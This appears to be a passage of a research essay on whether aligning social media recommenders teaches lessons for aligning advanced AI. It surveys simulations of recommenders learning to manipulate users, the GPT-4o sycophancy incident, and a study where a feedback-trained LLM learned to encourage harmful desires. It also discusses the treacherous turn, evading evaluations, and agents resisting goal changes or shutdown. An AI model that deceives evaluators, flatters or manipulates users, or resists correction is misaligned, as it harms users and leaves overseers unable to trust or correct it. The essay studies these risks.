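Feeds are easy to correct, but some of their problems have lasted a long time because people resisted fixing them. In 2020, Facebook's staff wanted to extend a fix to more kinds of post, but Zuckerberg refused to sacrifice engagement. Engineers could have changed the ranking whenever he agreed.

A feed can also do only a few kinds of things, even though it reaches an enormous number of people. X's algorithm changed some people's political opinions by ordering posts, but it could not copy itself to another computer or hire someone to protect it.

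Whether a system can tell it is being tested matters because of the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. Vendrov and Nixon feared that success with recommenders would create false confidence and so make a treacherous turn more likely. A recommender that can't tell when it is being tested can't behave better for the test, so engineers could get very good at testing recommenders without learning how to test a system that can detect tests and change its behavior during them.

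### Would it be better to work on advanced AI directly?

Even if recommenders could teach researchers something, Shah thought working on them for that reason was "dominated by just working directly on AI alignment". He added that personal fit would not usually change this, because some kinds of alignment research need the same skills as recommender work.

Vendrov and Nixon's own numbers support him. They estimated that doubling the effort on AI alignment would reduce the risk from AI 10 to 100 times as much as solving recommender alignment would. The doubling would have cost about $10 million a year, and they thought roughly 100 more people could solve a large part of the recommender problem, perhaps all of it, within a few years. If $10 million a year would pay for a similar number of people, those people would reduce AI risk far more by working on it directly. These figures are all guesses,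 but the ratio would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion.

They also identified what they considered the most serious objection from an effective altruist's point of view. Their economic picture predicted that companies would align their recommenders anyway, and if so, altruists should work on the parts of AI alignment that companies will neglect. They answered that outsiders could get recommenders aligned sooner. Earlier alignment helps users, but it is less useful for reducing AI risk unless researchers learn from it before the more capable systems are built.

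Recommenders were a more attractive subject in 2019, when the alternative was often a toy simulation. Researchers can now study chatbots and agents that write and run code. These are closer to the systems they worry about, so the case for studying recommenders as a substitute has weakened.

Casper's 2022 reply to Christiano's post gives the best case for near-term work in general. Casper lists recommenders with self-driving cars, search engines, AI weapons and several other applications. He argues that the problems these applications raise matter in themselves, that solving them would produce tools and lessons for higher-stakes problems, and that working on them would win allies for AI safety.

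Shah's point was about people motivated by advanced AI, so the importance of feeds in themselves does not answer it, though it matters to anyone who cares about both feeds and advanced AI. One commenter disagreed with Casper's emphasis on that importance, because many near-term problems would not meet effective altruists' usual standards of importance and neglectedness. But the commenter thought recommender alignment was the most obvious candidate to meet them, since so many people use the products and companies have little incentive to fix them.

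Some of the lessons Casper has in mind are about government. He expects efforts to reduce discrimination by AI and misuse of image generators to produce legal definitions of harm, ways for victims to seek redress, and a bureaucracy that could later obstruct the release of risky systems. Laws about feeds could do the same. This reply avoids the objection about planning, because a regulator's power to inspect a company does not depend on whether the company's software plans. But rules that suit one product may not suit another. Christiano replied to Casper that catastrophic risks need extremely different regulations from those for autonomous weapons or discrimination, though he allowed that people might repurpose some of them.

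Casper's argument about allies drew opposite reactions from his commenters. A deep learning researcher agreed with him and said some colleagues hesitated to get involved in AI safety because it was somewhat cliquey and dismissive. Another warned that the people who build AI regard many near-term safety advocates as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", and recommended keeping a distance from those advocates. Both could be right, since an alliance that attracts academics might put off engineers, but nobody in the discussion had data on which effect is larger.

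Some effective altruists also argue that working on recommenders would be good practice for dealing with powerful organisations. Big companies and governments will probably run advanced AI, and many people inside them may neglect its side effects, as people at platforms have neglected those of feeds. It is also easier to interest scientists, engineers, managers and politicians in YouTube's algorithm than in a hypothetical superintelligence, and some of them might go on to work on the harder problem.

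This kind of practice also avoids the objection about planning, because the organisations are similar even if the software isn't. The results so far are not very encouraging. Facebook had a working measure of posts that were "bad for the world" and weakened its use when visits fell. The incentives also differ, because much of a feed's harm falls on other people, whereas an AI takeover would also harm the company responsible. Executives might therefore be more willing to prevent a takeover.

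### Should the technical problem stay separate from its uses?

Supporters of recommender work sometimes expect an aligned feed to promote causes they favour, such as effective charities, meat substitutes and concern about the long-term future. A user who dislikes those causes could reasonably conclude that "alignment" means pushing other people's values.

Christiano feared a similar confusion over chatbots. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe from AI, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%. He welcomed tests of alignment techniques on existing systems, but worried that if companies used those techniques to make their products extremely inoffensive, frustrated customers might turn against alignment itself, which could undermine efforts to stop AI from killing everyone.

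One commenter on the post complained that alignment had turned into forcing AI to express the correct politics, which was the connection Christiano feared people would already be making. Christiano replied that even in the alignment work on ChatGPT, honesty and helpfulness each mattered more than political correctness.

His title suggests a sharper split than he intended. He wanted to separate a technique from the decisions people make with it. His argument is compatible with research on feeds, but it is a reason to avoid the broad definition of recommender alignment. That definition includes society's goals, so it makes every dispute about what a feed should promote a dispute about alignment. Under his narrower definition, engineers work out how to make a system pursue a chosen goal, while developers, customers and legislators argue about what that goal should be.

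That division should appeal to critics who think engineers have no authority to settle political questions. It doesn't remove their concern about power, though, because the ability to steer a system helps whoever controls it. When a commenter suggested that aligned AI might concentrate power in a few hands, Christiano replied that people who fear this should mostly oppose the harmful applications, or AI development altogether, rather than research that reduces the risk from AI.

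Casper did not dispute that inoffensive chatbots could cause a backlash, but he thought AI safety's failure to engage with near-term work caused a much bigger one. Christiano replied that he agreed with Casper's most important claims and that some near-term applications might be top priorities for altruists. He still wanted to be clear about his own goals, because people who misunderstood them would judge his research by the wrong standard or support it for the wrong reasons.

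Part of Christiano's reply weakens the case for spillover from recommenders in particular. Casper had hoped that work on feeds would improve methods for inferring what people truly want, but Christiano said that inferring the subtleties of human values was not a significant part of his research, and that almost everything he cared about involved very simple preferences. Whether someone would, on reflection, prefer more documentaries is a much subtler question than whether they want to stay alive.

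He was mostly concerned with two ways an AI system could mislead people. It might answer questions with what a human would say instead of what is true, or it might recognise an evaluation and behave differently once it believed it was free to act. He thought self-driving cars were unlikely to have the first problem, partly because researchers can check the facts about a road.

Feeds are a better comparison than cars because nobody can look up whether an evening of videos was good for someone. A model trained on survey answers learns what users say about their evenings, which may differ from how good those evenings were. The resemblance is limited, though, because Christiano worries that people can't extract the truth from a system that has it, whereas a recommender, as far as anyone knows, has no better information about the user's welfare hidden inside it.

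Casper doubted that the tools would differ much. He argued that any misaligned model has some inputs that make it do bad things, so a method for finding those inputs should be useful for cars too. Another commenter offered lie detection as a counterexample, because an unsafe car is usually unable to drive well rather than choosing not to. Casper replied that the underlying method, which compares a model's internal activity on contrasting inputs, could have other uses. Spillover therefore depends on whether researchers improve the general method or only its use on one kind of system.

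### What does the proxy theorem prove?

A more abstract argument for the analogy is that recommenders and superhuman agents might fail for the same mathematical reason. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them.

One of their examples is a recommender. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and a feed's true value is the sum of its scores on all four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure, so the designers tell the software to maximise the sum of those two.

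Suppose the feed starts with scores of 1 on the measured attributes and 7 on the others (these starting scores are invented), and the software raises the measured scores together:

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
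| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The optimisation helps at first because the original feed had too little of the measured attributes. Past a certain point, the true value falls while the proxy keeps rising, and the feed ends up worse than it started. A company that watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns how bad this can get. It relies on these conditions:

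- People always prefer more of each attribute, and increasing any attribute uses up limited resources.
- The proxy increases with the attributes it includes and ignores at least one that people value.
- For any level of true value, the affordable states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, gains elsewhere can't make up for an endless loss in one attribute.
- The robot keeps optimising until the proxy gets as high as it can, or rises without limit.

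Under these conditions, optimising the proxy will eventually push the true value to or below any given level, however bad, if an ignored attribute can fall far enough.

The proof starts with all the affordable states that are worth at least some level *u*. Because this set is closed and bounded, one of its states has the highest proxy score. Moving a small amount of resources from an ignored attribute to one that the proxy includes gives a new affordable state with a higher proxy score. But the old state had the highest score of any affordable state worth at least *u*, so the new one must be worth less than *u*. A robot that keeps raising the proxy must therefore leave the set of states worth at least *u*. The same reasoning works for any *u*, as long as the ignored attribute can still be reduced.

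The loss in the recommender example is bounded. True value stops falling at 14.14 because a diversity score of −3 would use as much of the limited resources as a score of 3, so lowering the score below zero frees no resources. The general theorem, by contrast, assumes that reducing an attribute always frees resources.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical discussion of the theorem, illustrates the role of the lower limit with an example. Suppose people value happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, equally, and can have any combination where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness. If beauty can't fall below 0, the optimiser ends with beauty at 0 and happiness at about 4.25, for a true value of about 4.25. That is a loss for people who started with 3 of each, but a gain for people who started with 2 of each.

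If beauty could fall to −100, happiness would rise to only about 4.32, while the true value would fall to about −95.7. The optimiser would give up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness, because its objective doesn't include beauty.

Neth points out this dependence on the lower limit. The theorem shows only that optimising a proxy would make things worse if some ignored attribute could fall far enough, not that it does so in any particular case. He also objects that the condition about closed and bounded sets rules out any measure of value with a worst possible level. Proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get, so he thinks the condition is too strong in one way and too weak in another. The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly the damage happens.

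Recommenders and superhuman agents differ most in the lower limit, or how far they can reduce what people value. A feed can bury every thoughtful post, but it can only order what people have written, and users can close the app. A superhuman agent with access to money, computers and factories could reduce many more things that people value, and much further. The same mathematics therefore suggests that a recommender would cause a limited loss, while a superhuman agent might cause a catastrophe.

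It also matters whose values the theorem describes. The designers in the example care about community well-being but leave it out of the objective because it is hard to measure. If a company cared only about revenue, its objective would leave out nothing it valued, and the theorem would predict no loss for the company, even though users might still lose a great deal.

Shared mathematics is a weak reason to study one system to understand another. Neth applies the same model to a university department that maximises its publication count and floods journals with variations of one paper. Few people would study that department's proxy problem to learn how to control a superhuman agent. NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) with a meta-review that was favourable overall but noted a concern about whether the results applied to current real-world settings.

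### Bad goals and lost control

The analogy does not extend to the remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. They found that a person can do better by updating the robot's objective over time, as its effects become clear. Recommender companies already do this, as their response to clickbait showed. A company that waits too long, as Facebook did with its measure of meaningful interactions, prolongs the harm, but it can still fix the objective whenever it chooses.

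The model assumes that the robot will accept the new objective. A superhuman agent might not, because replacing its goal would prevent it from achieving the old one. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described this problem of control as how people can keep power forever over entities that will eventually become more powerful than they are. Elsewhere, in a remark that Neth quotes, Russell compared a system with an incomplete objective to the genie in the lamp, which gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want.

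Recommenders are a good analogy for superhuman agents. They have shown that a plausible measure can go wrong, that early improvements can hide later damage, and that a company may keep a bad measure after its staff have found the problem. These are useful warnings for anyone who writes an objective for a more capable system.

Recommenders are a poor analogy for an agent that resists control. Vendrov and Nixon hoped that recommenders would help researchers make AI "corrigible", which they said involves, among other things, asking people what they really prefer. A feed is a good place to practise asking. But a corrigible agent must also let people change its goal or switch it off, even when that would prevent it from achieving its current goal, and engineers can't practise that on a ranking formula that has no incentive to preserve its weights.

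## Can a recommender learn to change its users?

Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this claim in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks can get more of them by changing people, because people with more predictable tastes are easier to serve. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) describe the worry that a recommender might choose posts for their long-term influence on a user, and not just because they suit the user's current interests.

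A recommender could learn to change its users without any engineer asking it to. Changing users would be an instrumental goal, one a system pursues because it helps with another goal. Alignment researchers fear that a superhuman agent would acquire money or power for the same reason, so a feed that had learned to change its users would be a small working example of what they fear.

Several things have to be true before a recommender can learn such a strategy:

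- What it shows people must change what they do later.
- Its training must reward it for that later behaviour. Its horizon, the number of future steps that count, therefore has to be longer than one recommendation.
- The later gain must be larger than whatever the strategy costs at the start.
- The system must explore, which means trying posts that don't currently look best, or it will never come across the strategy.

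Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that engineers can't easily remove the link between users' opinions and the reward. In their example, Alice and Bob are students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their click records are identical, yet Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics. Opinions that the platform can't observe therefore affect its reward, and its recommendations may affect those opinions. Deleting the click records would not help, because the system needs them to learn anything.

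### An example with two recommendations

Suppose a user sees two posts in a row (the probabilities are invented). The user has a 50% chance of clicking on a neutral post each time. The chance for a provocative post is only 40% at first, but reading it changes the user, who then has an 80% chance of clicking on the next one.

| | First post | Second post | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral both times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
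| Provocative both times | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A one-step ranker picks the neutral post because it gets 0.5 clicks, compared with 0.4 for the provocative one. A system that maximises clicks over both steps picks the provocative post because it loses 0.1 clicks now but gains 0.3 later.

Most reinforcement learning systems give later rewards less weight than immediate ones. If the second click is worth γ times as much as the first, the provocative post's total is 0.4 + 0.8γ and the other post's is 0.5 + 0.5γ, so the provocative post has the higher total whenever γ is greater than one third.

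A system that only showed neutral posts would never discover the 80%. But if it tried each sequence on 90 users, the difference of 0.2 clicks per user would be about twice its standard error, so a large platform could find this strategy in minutes. Longer strategies are harder to find. With three kinds of post and 30 recommendations, there are about 206 trillion possible sequences, so a system can't try them all and has to estimate the value of each step from what tends to follow it.

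The same numbers could describe a good change. The "provocative" post could be a first chess lesson, which is dull but teaches the user enough to enjoy the second. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that retelling an example with the same mathematics can make an objectionable influence look desirable. A platform therefore can't tell from clicks alone whether it has educated or manipulated its users.

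### Changing users without planning

A one-step ranker can also end up choosing the provocative post. Suppose the platform collects training data by showing some users two neutral posts and others two provocative ones, and its model ignores what each user saw before. Users click the first provocative post 40% of the time and the second 80% of the time, an average of 60%. The model predicts 0.6 for provocative posts, which includes the effect of having already seen one, and 0.5 for neutral posts, so the ranker starts showing provocative posts to everyone.

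Repeated retraining can also exaggerate small differences. A user may like football and politics equally but happen to click on politics slightly more often one week. The ranker then shows more politics, the user becomes more interested in it, and the next round of training data seems to confirm the ranker's prediction. If the user had happened to click more on football that week, they might have become more interested in football instead.

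These feedback loops differ from planning because the ranker never gives up an expected click now to get more later. They also need different remedies. A shorter horizon would stop a planner from making that trade, but it would not affect a loop in a system that already optimizes only for the next step. To address such a loop, engineers could record what users had seen before, or keep testing posts that the model currently underrates.

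Even a rule that never learns can change people. In Carvalho's toy society, one such rule introduced cooperators to cooperators and cheats to cheats. To Carvalho's surprise, it produced less cooperation than introducing people at random. This may be because the cheats had fewer cooperators nearby to copy, though Carvalho did not test this explanation.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how developers can accidentally lengthen a system's horizon. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, for instance by changing its users. An incentive to do this is "hidden" if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive were absent.

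In one of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a whole point in the next round. An agent trained only on its present reward should never cooperate, and agents trained with the standard algorithms almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Agents that had been cooperating tended to score better, so the selection process copied them, even though each agent was still trained only on its present reward.

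Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without any selection. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much each action is worth, and set it to count only the present reward. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, with defecting after defecting, which loses half a point. The same error affects the ranker that predicted 0.6 for provocative posts.

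A company does something loosely similar to population-based training when it tests several versions of a feed and keeps the one that retains the most users. Krueger and colleagues did not study launch decisions, so the comparison is speculative. But a two-week test covers a much longer period than a prediction of the next click, so the company could select a feed that changes its users even if nobody trained the feed to do so.

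The researchers also built a toy news site in which showing users a topic always increased their interest in it, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. Some drift in interests was therefore certain, and the experiment tested whether population-based training would increase it. Over 20 runs, the recommenders with this training became accurate sooner, and their users' interests moved faster and further.

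Among recommenders with less than about 60% accuracy, however, those with population-based training caused less drift than equally accurate ordinary ones. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that it could not benefit from its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

### What simulated recommenders learned to do

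Kasirzadeh and Evans gave a Q-learning algorithm a longer horizon. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Every right-wing article made this user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to 75%. Left-wing articles likewise made right-wing users more likely to click on right-wing ones. The researchers based this highly simplified rule on evidence that seeing opposing views can make people more partisan.

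The algorithm learned a three-phase strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, although few users clicked on them. In the second half it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click on.

For the strongly left-wing user, each right-wing article reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If seven were enough to reach the maximum, they would reduce clicks by 2.1 in total, and 15 left-wing articles afterwards would bring in about 5.3 more clicks than before. The algorithm did not use this strategy on centrists, whom it could not influence in any way that increased total clicks.

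Shah and Vendrov had argued about whether recommenders that use reinforcement learning can plan. This experiment shows that a recommender can learn a strategy that nobody programmed in, and whose early steps make sense only because of the later ones. That supports Vendrov, but the algorithm learned the strategy by trial and error over many sessions, which is how Shah said most such systems work. It did use the same strategy on new users with different starting probabilities, but it described every user by the same six counts of recommendations and clicks. That made the task much easier than working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

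The manipulation may have gained few extra clicks. A cruder recommender, which chose the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate, received a similar number. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because the algorithm kept settling on manipulation when an alternative was nearly as good. However, about three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side, so the cruder recommender also polarised users a little by accident. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks a recommender with no influence would get.

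Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) came closer to Russell's scenario in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle. All the users started near 130 degrees, but they chose less randomly when their preferences were around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved most users' preferences to one spot. A one-step recommender had the same effect, but much more weakly.

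The researchers then scored each recommender's output against three sets of preferences: the ones users had at the time, their original ones, and the ones they would have developed after seeing random content. The last set stands in for how people might change without a recommender.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random content |
|---|---|---|---|
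| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning increased engagement by 31% over the one-step recommender, and a company that measured only engagement would have called this an improvement. But the content it showed users had slightly negative value by their original standards.

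The penalty in the last row discourages a recommender from showing things that users would not have liked without its influence. It worked well in the simulation. The penalised version had 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one and 8% less than the one-step recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Facebook was unwilling to give up engagement for much better established benefits, so a company might well refuse to use the penalty.

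A real platform can't observe users' preferences directly, so it would also have to predict how they will change. The researchers trained a model to do this from the simulated users' clicks. Encouragingly, the model ranked the recommenders correctly. But it estimated the unpenalised recommender's score on users' original preferences at 1.28, when the true score was −0.08, so it overrated the system for which a warning mattered most.

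These simulations show that reinforcement learning can find and use opportunities to change people, but not how often real platforms offer such opportunities. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where manipulation would be rewarded, and Kasirzadeh and Evans describe theirs as highly abstracted from an industrial system.

A recommender can also harm users without changing them. In a simulation from *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022), a one-step recommender picked one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day. Whether the user watched to the end depended partly on their preferences and partly on their weakness for tricks such as cliffhangers, neither of which changed. A recommender given both the preferences and the weaknesses got users to finish the video about 77% of the time, compared with 46% for one that always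 picked the video they would prefer. On a scale where doing something else is worth 0, users lost about 2.4 points with the first recommender and gained about 3 with the second.

When people watch more and regret it, the feed may only have selected the kind of videos they already found hard to resist, so this doesn't show that it changed their tastes.

### Whose preferences should a recommender serve?

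Carroll and colleagues show in a 2024 paper why keeping a recommender's horizon short doesn't always remove its incentive to change users. Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them if he did. The first one is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth 100 to the person he has become. Showing him conspiracy theories breaks even over two steps, but from three steps onwards the system maximises reward by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

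They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and a permanent change from one to the other. If the change raises the long-run average reward, a system with a long enough horizon will always make it.

By contrast, a longer horizon can help with clickbait, which drives people away over time. A one-step system keeps showing it, while a system with a longer horizon can learn to stop. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The best horizon therefore depends on whether the harm eventually reduces the reward, which it doesn't in Bob's case because he is a satisfied customer.

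Carroll and colleagues then compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences a system should serve when a person's preferences can change:

| What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the preferences the person has then | Rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Satisfaction by the person's final preferences | Rewards any change that the person ends up approving of |
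| Satisfaction by the person's original preferences | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Satisfaction by the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often leaves the system doing nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Still rewards clickbait |
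| Satisfaction by one "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Only improvements that every version of the person would accept | Often leaves the system doing nothing |

The third answer can even push people away from their original preferences. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. A system that served his original preferences would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it.

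These are toy examples with no data from real users. That matters less here than it did for the simulations, because Carroll and colleagues want to show that each answer can fail, and one example is enough to show it. They also assume that the system knows exactly what every version of a person wants, so better measurement would not remove the difficulty.

This is a serious problem for recommender alignment. Vendrov and Nixon's goal of serving what users would want on reflection is a version of the seventh answer. It may be a good choice, but it is a moral one about which version of a person has authority over the others. Letting users set their own weights does not avoid the problem, because the feed may already have influenced the person who sets them. A democratic body with authority over a feed would face the same problem, since the feed could influence its voters.

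### How far ahead do real recommenders look?

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote about the "growing ubiquity" of social media based on reinforcement learning. But in *RecoMind* (2025), a paper from Pinterest, the engineers Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues write that the use of reinforcement learning in web-scale recommenders "remains scarce". They attribute this to the difficulty of exploring hundreds of millions of items and the effort of rebuilding existing software.

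Their own system looks ahead to the end of a session, which runs from when a user starts browsing to when they leave. They trained it on simulated users whose reactions came from an existing one-step model. Its reward is a weighted sum of predicted reactions, much like the score X gives each post. In an online test on a video platform, the system increased the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. Sessions with at least ten interactions became 4.71% deeper.

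The test shows that planning ahead can improve a recommender's results on a real service, but not that anyone's preferences changed. The system could have done better by putting videos in a more enjoyable order, and ten seconds of viewing is weak evidence of the "satisfaction" in the paper's subtitle. The simulator also keeps its description of a user's interests fixed during the session and adds only their latest reactions. The system could therefore learn that one video makes the next more appealing, but its training could not reward it for changing someone's tastes over several months.

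Some recommenders that use reinforcement learning may hardly look ahead at all. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) write that the training of two deployed recommenders, OneRec and OxygenREC, mainly makes them agree with an existing ranking model and does not optimise long-term reward. They were presenting a rival method, so they had a reason to stress this limitation, but their account is still a reason not to treat every mention of reinforcement learning as evidence that a system optimises for the long term.

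Their music recommender does maximise reward over a session, though they tested it only on recorded data and with simulated responses. Each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a like ten songs ahead is worth about 35% of a like now, and one 50 songs ahead about 0.5%. A discount of 0.9 is well above the one third at which the provocative post becomes the better choice in the two-step example. Such a system could gain from a quick change in mood or curiosity, but almost nothing from a change that took months.

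Other companies do reward what happens after the session. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a test on a working audio recommender that scores each item partly on its "stickiness", which reflects how much people keep listening to it after discovering it. The paper reports large benefits from estimating stickiness sooner. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues also lists optimising for engagement as something companies already do, and cites work on user retention at a "billion scale" short-video service.

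The audio recommender can estimate how sticky each item is and favour the stickiest, which would include habit-forming items, without planning a sequence of recommendations. In the two-step example, a system that recorded the total clicks following each first post would also pick the provocative one. A reward that covers later behaviour can therefore favour content that changes people, even if the software makes one choice at a time. Whether that is a harm depends on the habit, and people may be glad to have found a podcast they listen to every week.

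Research on longer horizons often still uses engagement as a proxy for satisfaction. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) compares methods on two datasets and treats longer interaction as a sign of long-term satisfaction, a measure that would count Bob the conspiracy theorist as a success.

### What would a test on real users look like?

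In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable preference shift recommenders cause in practice. The simulations since then don't provide that measurement, and the tests on working services measured what people watched or listened to, not whether their preferences had changed. The experiment on X's algorithm found that a real feed can change political opinions, but it did not find that the algorithm had learned to do so because it increased engagement, so that last step in Russell's argument remains a conjecture.

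A company could partly test whether a recommender learns to change its users by giving some users a long-horizon recommender and others a one-step recommender for several months. It would then show everyone the same random selection of posts and compare what they chose. If the groups chose differently, the longer horizon had changed what people wanted, or at least what they clicked on.

Finding out whether the system had learned to exploit that change is harder. Kasirzadeh and Evans would ask whether it would make different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Engineers can't test this on real users, but they could train a second recommender on simulated users whose preferences never change and compare its choices with the first one's. The most suspicious difference would be if the first system showed early posts that it predicted few people would click on, and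 clicks on something else then rose.

Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that experiments on real users would raise ethical questions. But companies already test long-horizon recommenders on their users to see whether engagement goes up, and they could measure how users' preferences change in the same tests.

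## Did lessons from recommenders carry over to chatbots and AI agents?

Vendrov and Nixon guessed in 2019 that solving recommender alignment would solve 1–10% of the general alignment problem. That estimate remains untested because nobody has solved recommender alignment. But they also expected work on recommenders to help with general alignment before then. That can now be checked, because companies run chatbots with hundreds of millions of users and agents that write and run code, and they could have applied the lessons to both.

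Three things would count as spillover. Researchers might have developed a method for recommenders and then used it on a more capable system. A warning from recommender research might have led somebody to build or test such a system differently. Or a researcher might have learned from recommenders and then done useful work on chatbots or agents. The help has to come from recommender work. A chatbot failing the way a feed does isn't enough, because people who had never studied feeds could have made the same mistake and found the same remedy.

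### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

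OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The company chooses how much each signal counts, much as a platform chooses the weights in its ranking formula. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

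A hypothetical example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, and users give a thumbs-up to 50% of candid replies and 80% of flattering ones. If the total reward is the primary signal plus *w* × P(thumbs-up), the candid reply scores higher only when *w* is below 2/3. It leads 1.05 to 1.00 at *w* = 0.5 but trails 1.3 to 1.4 at *w* = 1.

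A thumbs-up is an explicit judgement, closer to a survey answer than to a click, but it still pushed the model towards sycophancy. This is awkward for supporters of recommender alignment, who often want platforms to rely less on clicks and more on what people say they value. The problem may be that people press the button immediately. A forum post also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's early explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Asking people a month later whether the advice had helped might work better, although it would be slow and the answers would be hard to connect to any single reply. In this case, recommender designers could learn more from the chatbot than chatbot designers could learn from recommenders.

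OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. Its automated test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users' approval therefore influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to launch. Krueger and colleagues had similarly found in simulations that selecting among agents favoured behaviour that the agents' own training did not reward. A company that removed the thumbs-up signal from training could still end up with a model that flattered users if it kept launching whichever version users liked best in a short test.

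OpenAI then responded as platforms had to clickbait, by recognising the problem, starting to add tests for it and changing its process. It promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when tests on users looked good. Four years earlier, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues had criticised platforms for dealing with problems only once they were widespread. OpenAI's account does not mention recommenders, and nothing in it suggests that this criticism influenced the company before the update.

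OpenAI's flattering model looks more like clickbait than like Facebook's quarrelsome feed, because OpenAI did not want the flattery and reversed the change within days. Facebook kept its measure of meaningful interactions for years after its staff found problems with it. But the change may also have been easier for OpenAI to reverse, since the flattery was embarrassing and the old model was ready to use.

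The evidence about the cause is limited. OpenAI published its account a week after the release and called it an early assessment. The company did not report comparing versions of the model trained with and without the thumbs-up signal, which would show how much that signal contributed. Other changes in the update, including one to the chatbot's memory of its users, may also have contributed.

### What happens when approval is the only reward?

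Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested a more extreme version of the same idea. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, used the newly trained model to collect more conversations, and repeated the process.

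They used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different starting points in total:

| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Supporting the desire | To encourage it |
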